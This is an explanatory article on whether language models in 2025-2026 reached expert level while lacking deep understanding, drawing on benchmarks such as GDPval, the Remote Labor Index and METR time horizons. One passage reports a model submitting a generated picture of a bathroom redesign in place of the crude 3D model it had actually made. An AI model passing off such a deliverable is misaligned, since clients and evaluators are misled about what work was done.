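# Language models at expert level in 2025 and the question of deep understanding

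## The claim about language models in 2025 and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known product of this kind. One forecast from the early 2020s was that by 2025 language models would outperform human experts at the time on many tasks but still struggle with deep understanding. Deep understanding here means a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which makes it possible to explain the subject, apply it, adapt it to new cases and correct mistakes in it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar forecast in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), but he separated the tasks models would and wouldn't master mainly by how long they take a person, and he made no claim about deep understanding.

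By February 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time) matched or beat experts on standardised tests in a growing range of subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In October, researchers were still questioning whether high scores reflect robust reasoning, as in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

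Both halves of the claim can be true of the same system. Suppose a student has little time to prepare for a statistics exam. From ten years of past papers, she learns that question 4 always requires calculating a confidence interval from a sample, which is a range of plausible values for the quantity that the sample estimates. She practises the steps until she makes no mistakes, and she earns 85%, more than some classmates who spent the year on the theory. Later, a friend who is planning a survey asks her how many people he must question to make his range half as wide. The answer is four times as many, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. She never practised this kind of question, so she guesses twice as many, and her friend's survey is too small.

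Anyone with the marking scheme can check the 85%, but checking whether she understands intervals is harder. An examiner must first decide what understanding them would involve, and then write questions that her drilling could not have covered. Even then, she might answer wrongly for some reason other than a lack of understanding. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who can pass by cheating, without knowing the material, and one who knows it but can fail because of anxiety.

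### How a language model learns

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds the model one stretch at a time. For each position the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the real token gets a higher probability. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the standard measure of error as cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens it is

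L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t),

the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half for the right token costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6.

Many tokens are easy to predict, but others are harder. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a test sentence about someone who tries to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. "Jars" looks plausible because it has just appeared, but the right answer is "glow sticks", and a system needs some way of tracking what goes into what to get it right reliably. Training a model to predict the next word can therefore push it towards skills that look like more than word-matching.

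Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the same point on a larger scale, arguing that text on the internet records the products of human argument and calculation, so a model that predicts it better also gets better at reproducing those products. Researchers have found that prediction error falls smoothly, following a formula, as developers increase the model's size, the amount of text and the computing power in the right proportions. These "scaling laws" account for much of the investment in the field. In their original form, however, they describe only how well a model predicts text similar to its training text, so they do not guarantee how well it will answer a legal question that no one has asked before.

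Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use curated examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Developers can base the reward on human preferences to make chatbots helpful and polite. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or computer code, they can base the reward on whether the answer is right, which is called a verifiable reward. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. He thinks "just next-token prediction" correctly describes the mechanism but poorly describes what the finished system can do.

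In late 2024, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on computation at the time of use. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that reinforcement learning trained the model to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving its answer. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American school students in mathematics, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a training method that compares groups of the model's outputs against fixed rules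 and needs no labelled data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and offers a justification for every line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Part of the gain comes from extra computation. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a network design that does a limited amount of computation in the pass that produces each token. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that many problems with a long series of dependent steps cannot be solved in one pass. Each intermediate step that the model writes down gives it another pass.

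The reward used in training matters for the claim about understanding. If it depends only on the final answer, the model's working goes unchecked. Such training may drill a model in the types of problem it happened to include. It may also favour general methods, because they solve more of a varied set of problems. Scores on similar problems would rise in either case.

### Benchmarks and what can go wrong with them

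A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with one another or with people. GPQA Diamond, for example, has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Kearns objects that the field tends to report such scores as if they were abilities. Most users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and a particular mathematics test is useful only so far as it measures that. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and they use the term "construct validity" for whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure.

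Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. An examiner can leave out a question that people who answer the others correctly almost never get wrong, but a model might answer the others correctly and still get that one wrong.

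Claiming that a model performs at expert level requires an expert baseline, meaning the measured performance of named or sampled specialists on the same tasks, under stated time, tools and pay. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, has an unusually careful baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. At least two of these specialists then attempted each task, under the same limits on time and computing power and with the same AI system to write the code. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task, which is a higher bar than the average attempt.

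Such details can change the result of a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore lists among the details to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the model's. In a case Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at judging sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

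A baseline also applies only to the tasks used to measure it. OpenAI reported that o1 had outscored the PhD holders the company recruited to answer GPQA Diamond questions, but added that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because popular benchmarks are public, people discuss them online, and developers gather text from the internet in bulk. Most developers do not track or disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Contamination is worse than the statistics student's use of past papers, because she had not seen the exam she sat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likens the model to a student who, in some cases, has received the complete set of questions beforehand. The paper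 treats benchmark scores as a mixture of memorised material, real generalisation between examples the model has met, and reliance on surface wording, in proportions that a single percentage does not show. It proposes keeping the questions secret and also testing reworded versions.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K were no longer useful for telling the best models apart. By 2026, Stanford HAI was reporting that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months. A saturated test provides little evidence about further progress, and it cannot show whether two models with nearly perfect scores differ in what they understand.

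### Competence and comprehension

From here on, competence means reliable success at a range of tasks, however that success comes about, and comprehension means deep understanding. The statistics student is competent at the kind of question on the exam but has little comprehension of confidence intervals.

Linguists use "competence" in nearly the opposite sense, which goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a speaker's competence is her idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and her performance is her actual use of the language under the constraints of the moment. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence is still competent. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the idea to machines, defining performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.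 In these terms, the student performed well but lacked competence. Similarly, according to *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a model can score better by solving a wider range of problems without being competent across the whole family. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) instead distinguishes formal competence, the capacities for producing and comprehending a language, from functional competence, the capacities for using it to get things done in the world.

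The linguists' distinction is still useful as a caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to make the point that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf take an example from earlier experiments on grammar. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" is a better sentence than "every child have studied", or she can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results. A model can evidently learn a rule of grammar and still do badly when asked for an explicit judgment.

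Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but the claim about 2025 does not depend on whether language models are conscious. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have and, in his view, language models lack. A forecaster can set experience aside and ask whether a model has the kind of understanding that carries over to new cases.

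### What is at stake for a forecaster

A forecaster wants to know what a model will do next year in a law office or a laboratory, on work for which nobody has written a test. Her best evidence is often the model's scores on existing tests, which extrapolate well to unfamiliar work if the model has comprehension and poorly if it doesn't.

Millière and Rathkopf contrast a system that looks up sums in a giant memorised table with one that has learned a general method of adding. If the table covers every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, it has a million entries, and both systems will score 100% on numbers of up to three digits, however many questions the test includes. The table has no entries for four-digit numbers, but the method still works on them. A forecast based on the perfect score would therefore be right about the method and badly wrong about the table. Language models presumably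 fall somewhere between the two, perhaps at different points for different subjects.

Tuning models for a particular test makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed predictions for a well-known programming benchmark and reported that some forecasters had expected fast progress partly because many developers tune their models to do well on it. Such tuning is a sensible reason to predict a high score but a poor reason to expect equal gains in programming very unlike the benchmark.

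How much this matters depends on how unfamiliar the work is, and people already disagreed in 2023 about whether models could handle unfamiliar problems. A reader replied to Ngo's forecast by imagining a person who spends weeks taking apart a strange machine, unlike anything described on the internet, until they have a mental model good enough to answer new questions about it at once. The reader doubted that a language model could ever do the same. Ngo was unsure. He answered that most human knowledge *is* on the internet, so a critic would have to cherry-pick questions that appear nowhere on it, and that a model has presumably also inferred a good deal that nobody wrote down. If most valuable work resembles something in the training data, a model could do much of it with little comprehension, though that seems least likely for original research.

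## What it means to perform at expert level

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5's work matched or surpassed a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a benchmark of office work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that the same model did acceptable work on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. Both benchmarks compare the model's work with that of a professional experienced in the same kind of work.

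Both figures can be right, because the result of a comparison with experts depends on which experts take part, how much time and which tools each side gets, who grades the work, how the tasks are sampled, and whether the comparison measures average quality or reliability.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used American economic statistics to select 44 occupations, among them lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Within each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of GDP, it chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital work. People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own jobs. Each writer needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14.

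A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. In an example from Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must use a list of steps and a set of screenshots to write a manual on handling reservations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

To score a model, the team gives it the same request and files. Another professional from the occupation then compares the model's work with the human's, both unlabeled, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The original study used 220 tasks, which OpenAI has made public. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three people graded each output, so a model's score rested on 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes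 and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval scores usually count wins and ties together, so a model that only equals the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would split the other 79% evenly, so each would win or tie about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 was above that level, with 71% wins or ties and 29% losses. GPT-5.5 is well above it, unless ties have become much more common.

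### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 people through the freelancing website Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, the team had 240, each with a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, though a few very long projects raise the average to 28.9 hours. The median price was $200.

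One project Brand and Burnham describe requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The team keeps 230 of the 240 projects private to reduce the risk of contamination.

Three evaluators judge whether the model's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they commissioned. The majority decides, and the percentage of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because nearly all of the early work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 5% of projects at random would agree about 90% of the time.

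Many of the early failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One model returned an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

GPT-5.5's score of 6.3% means it succeeded on about 15 projects. With so few, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so the Index doesn't clearly show which is better, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic that scored 8.3%. But chance can't explain the gap of almost 79 points between the two benchmarks.

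### Why one model gets both scores

Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of file involved. GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, and the results are typically text or Microsoft Office documents. The Index favoured projects whose results evaluators could see or hear in a web browser, so it leans towards video, design, 3D modelling and sound. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at such work than at text. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

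The models also use different tools from human freelancers. A designer might use Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing physical objects, but neither runs on the models' Linux computers, so the models have to use free alternatives. In the first round of tests, according to Brand and Burnham, models also had only an hour per project and little relevant software. By the time of GPT-5.5, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain that model's low score.

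The effect of project length is harder to judge. Projects on the Index take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and Brand and Burnham give this as one reason for the lower scores on the Index. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on Index projects that took people longer. Models still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they can do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

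A third benchmark also suggests that length isn't the main cause. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours, and about 90% of them need only a written answer. In February 2026 the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Mercor's experts had revised the tasks to make them harder for models and put the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. A language model graded each answer against a list of required facts. Scores on short tasks with written answers can therefore be high or low, depending on how the designers choose and present the tasks.

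The grading criteria also differ. On GDPval, a professional picks the better of two pieces of work, even though a client might have rejected both, while on the Index a deliverable must be good enough to accept.

The choice of experts explains little. GDPval's professionals had worked at places such as Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital and were probably at least as accomplished in their fields as the freelancers were in theirs.

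A gap between two measures does not by itself show a lack of understanding, because it can come from tools, file formats or the length of the task. A model that cannot operate the client's design software will fail an architecture project however much it understands about buildings, and so would a human architect who could not operate it. Some of the failures may still involve comprehension. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of them to models' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, and correcting mistakes is part of deep understanding. But checking a 3D model also requires opening it, turning it around and seeing what is wrong.

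Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Both exclude work that requires talking to a client or a colleague, and both supply all the necessary information at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results, not that whole professions will disappear.

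### How the scores changed from 2025 to 2026

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly, though from very different starting points.

| Date | Best GDPval score (wins and ties) | Best Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| December 2025 | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | |
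| July 2026 | | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* described GPT-5.2 as the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", and attributed the 70.9% to expert human judges. OpenAI did not state who graded GPT-5.5. This matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time in the original study, while the human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for a newer model, has tables of results on other professional benchmarks but none for GDPval.

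Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety and the official table, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now give 15.8%, which was the highest score in the table on 23 July 2026.

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The first models had a budget of $30 per project. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second AI agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out, and the Center reports that this improved results. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a fairer measure of progress, because both ran with the same software and the same kind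 of critic, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Its larger budget may have helped a little, but the Center had set the budgets so that few projects would reach them.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall score for four earlier products matched the human figure of 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the human figure of 6.25%, and gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from the humans. It still put the models in roughly the right order. According to the Center, an AI judge has the same trouble with professional software as the models it grades. For example, a judge that never opens the 3D file won't discover that the attractive picture of the bathroom is fake.

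### Average quality and reliability

A good win rate can hide serious failures because it counts a catastrophic result the same as a narrow loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the professional. The experts most often rated the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six in ten comparisons, so this comes to roughly two catastrophic results per hundred comparisons.

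An employer who can't tell in advance which results are bad has to check all of them. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when an expert reviews each result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time,

where w is the share of results that are good enough. The professionals took 404 minutes on average, a review took 109, and w was 39%. The model itself needed only four or five minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would without the model. If w were 85% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 175 minutes and the work would go 2.3 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would be spent on review.

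METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, includes reliability in its measurements. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how often a model succeeds at the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate. Both lengths refer to how long the task takes a person, which can be very different from how long the model works on it.

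On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who can check the results and throw half of them away may care about the first figure. For someone who needs the work to be right most of the time, the second is more useful, and even then one attempt in five fails. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

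where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve holds for very short tasks, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about two minutes.

Small error rates can make a model unreliable on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model would finish the whole task more than twice as often.

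The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never fixes them. If the model fixed half of its mistakes, the 37% would rise to about 61%. This may be one reason adding a critic helped on the Remote Labor Index.

A steady risk of error can't fully explain Opus 4.5's results, though. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% time horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes. The model must therefore have failed some short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to their length. The same seems to be true of freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not fit its data.

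Time horizons are also hard to estimate once a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set. One of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR calculated it after discarding some of the results, which removed the data for several long tasks. The trade magazine R&D World reported that METR did not consider any of its figures for this model a robust measurement.

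### A dispute over the human baseline

Choosing which experts to compare models with includes choosing when to measure them. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for the probability of events that have not happened yet, such as whether a price will rise above a certain level. The answers don't exist when the models make their forecasts, so the training data cannot contain them. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

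In forecasting, the human experts are superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. Some claimed in 2026 that AI had matched them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores date from 2024.

The objection is reasonable because some sets of questions are easier than others. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions from 2024, where lower is better, and a model scores 0.10 on questions from 2026. If the newer questions are easier and the superforecasters would have scored 0.08 on them, the model is still behind. Researchers can adjust the scores for difficulty, but they then have to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. The superforecasters may also have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves.

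None of this shows that the models are worse than superforecasters. The models could even be ahead, if the newer questions are harder. The most direct way to settle it would be to give both groups the same new questions on the same day and state whether the superforecasters may use AI.

### A definition of expert-level performance

A model performs at expert level if its results are at least as good as those of specific experts. A claim of expert-level performance needs to state which experts the model was compared with and when, how much time and which tools each side had, who graded the results, what body of work the tasks came from and how they were chosen, and whether the claim concerns average quality or how often the work meets a fixed standard.

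A forecast can leave some of these questions open. Ngo's, for example, compares models with experts who have limited time, but that does not settle who should judge the results.

By this definition, GPT-5.2 performed at expert level in December 2025 on GDPval, a set of self-contained digital tasks from 44 occupations. The experts were professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who used their usual tools and took about seven hours per task. The model could search the web and run code. Other professionals compared the results, and performance was measured by how often they preferred each side's work. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, where the standard is work a client would accept, no model had come close to expert level by late July 2026.

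## Forecasts for 2025 and how they turned out

In 2021, the best language model could solve 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from school mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the benchmark, wanted to know how fast that figure would rise. He commissioned a forecasting contest with questions that ran to June 2025.

### Two contests from before ChatGPT

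The contest took place on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. In August and September 2021, forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On MATH, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score by then was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far above the range they considered likely.

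Some of the error on MATH was bad luck. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But a longer-range forecast was also too low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%.

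Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which consists of small photographs altered slightly to make an image classifier choose the wrong label. A system that recognised a cat by the features that make it a cat would probably not call it a frog because some pixels had changed, so this benchmark comes closer than the others to testing whether a skill survives a change in the input. However, it tests image classifiers rather than language models, and the score was only somewhat lower than forecast.

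Forecasts improved after the first year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. He was slightly too high on MATH, where the best score was 69.6%, and slightly too low on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), one forecaster's review of old predictions, includes a bolder forecast that AI would reach expert level on MATH in 2023. The best score that year was 84.3%, but the model that achieved it could run code, which makes many contest problems much easier.

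The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, held a larger contest from June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the rules rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

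Four of those questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
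| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A probability of 2.3% means odds of about 42 to 1 against. The same improvements in language models helped to produce all four outcomes, so they shouldn't count as four separate mistakes. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low forecasts, because the same superforecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

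The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's announcement that an advanced version of its model Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly in 2025 and scored 35 points. That score was exactly the gold threshold, and it means the model earned nothing for the sixth problem. The organisers set new problems every year, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but a developer can train a model on decades of published problems of the same type.

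Across all 38 questions in the tournament, individual participants did no better than an algorithm that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but even the median did not clearly beat the algorithm.

### Ngo's predictions from 2023

Richard Ngo made his forecast in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. People were arguing about when AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work that people can do. Ngo proposed replacing this single threshold with a scale. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time t for the task.

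A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in pictures and telling whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short text. One-hour tasks include sitting exams, writing short articles, giving legal opinions and learning the rules of a new game. One-month tasks include writing a large piece of software and making a scientific discovery. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. The scale is more demanding than METR's time horizon because a t-AGI has to beat experts on most kinds of task.

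Ngo used time as the measure partly because, he argued, a model gets further from the situations in its training the longer a task goes on. A system that understands its subject well should suffer less from this than one that relies on familiar patterns, although even a knowledgeable person can lose track of a long project.

Ngo then listed things he thought neural networks would do by the end of 2025. He gave each a probability of more than 50%, so a few misses would not count against him. He said he actually expected them to take about two years, but had added nine months because other people might apply stricter standards.

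He expected models to design, code and distribute whole apps on their own, except the most complex. By the end of 2025, the best model could fix about 81% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, Claude Opus 4.5 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts nearly five hours. The prediction was probably right, but the evidence is indirect because fixing an existing program is different from building and releasing a new one.

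Another prediction was that models would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. That was wrong. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser, spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Because the prediction covered any such task, one ordinary counterexample is enough to refute it. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 implies a success rate of about 88% on ten-minute tasks, which would be impressive as an average but is well short of what was predicted.

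Ngo also expected neural networks to have proved at least one new theorem, and they probably had. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that AGI has arrived but accept that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They were writing in 2026, so those solutions may have come after Ngo's deadline.

He also predicted coherent five-minute films, after first considering twenty minutes. On the Remote Labor Index in 2025, one model delivered only eight seconds of an eight-minute video, which suggests that he was too optimistic. But a single failure by a general-purpose system is weak evidence, because a specialised video generator might have done better.

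Some of the predictions are hard to grade. Ngo thought AI would beat any human at writing practical multi-step plans, meaning that its plans would be better than any individual's when averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. Nobody is likely to run that test. He also expected AI to write "publishable" books of 50,000 words, but he didn't specify which publishers would count.

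It's also unclear whether the models of late 2025 were one-hour AGIs. GPT-5.2 did better than professionals on GDPval, whose tasks took them about seven hours on average, well beyond what Ngo's timetable required for office work. But the models seem to have been weaker at games. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviews her earlier predictions for that year, including a probability of about 80% that by the end of 2026 an AI without special training would match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game of about the same difficulty. She evidently didn't think any AI could do it when the year began.

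Ngo was on firmer ground about what models would *not* do. He expected the best humans to stay ahead at writing novels, at pursuing a plan reliably over several days, and at making scientific breakthroughs. All three predictions seem to have been right for 2025:

- **Novels.** Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, went through a list of ten hard tasks, one of which is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. She thought AI could perhaps do one of the ten, and that one was reading comprehension.
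- **Plans over several days.** In the autumn of 2025, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, half of which had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours.
- **Breakthroughs.** OpenAI, in a forecast from 2025 that Taylor quotes, expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The mathematical results of 2026 came sooner than that, but after Ngo's deadline.

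Ngo's list therefore comes close to the claim that models would beat experts at many tasks and still lack something. He expected them to lack the ability to keep working on a task for a long time, which he measured in hours and days.

### The AI Digest survey

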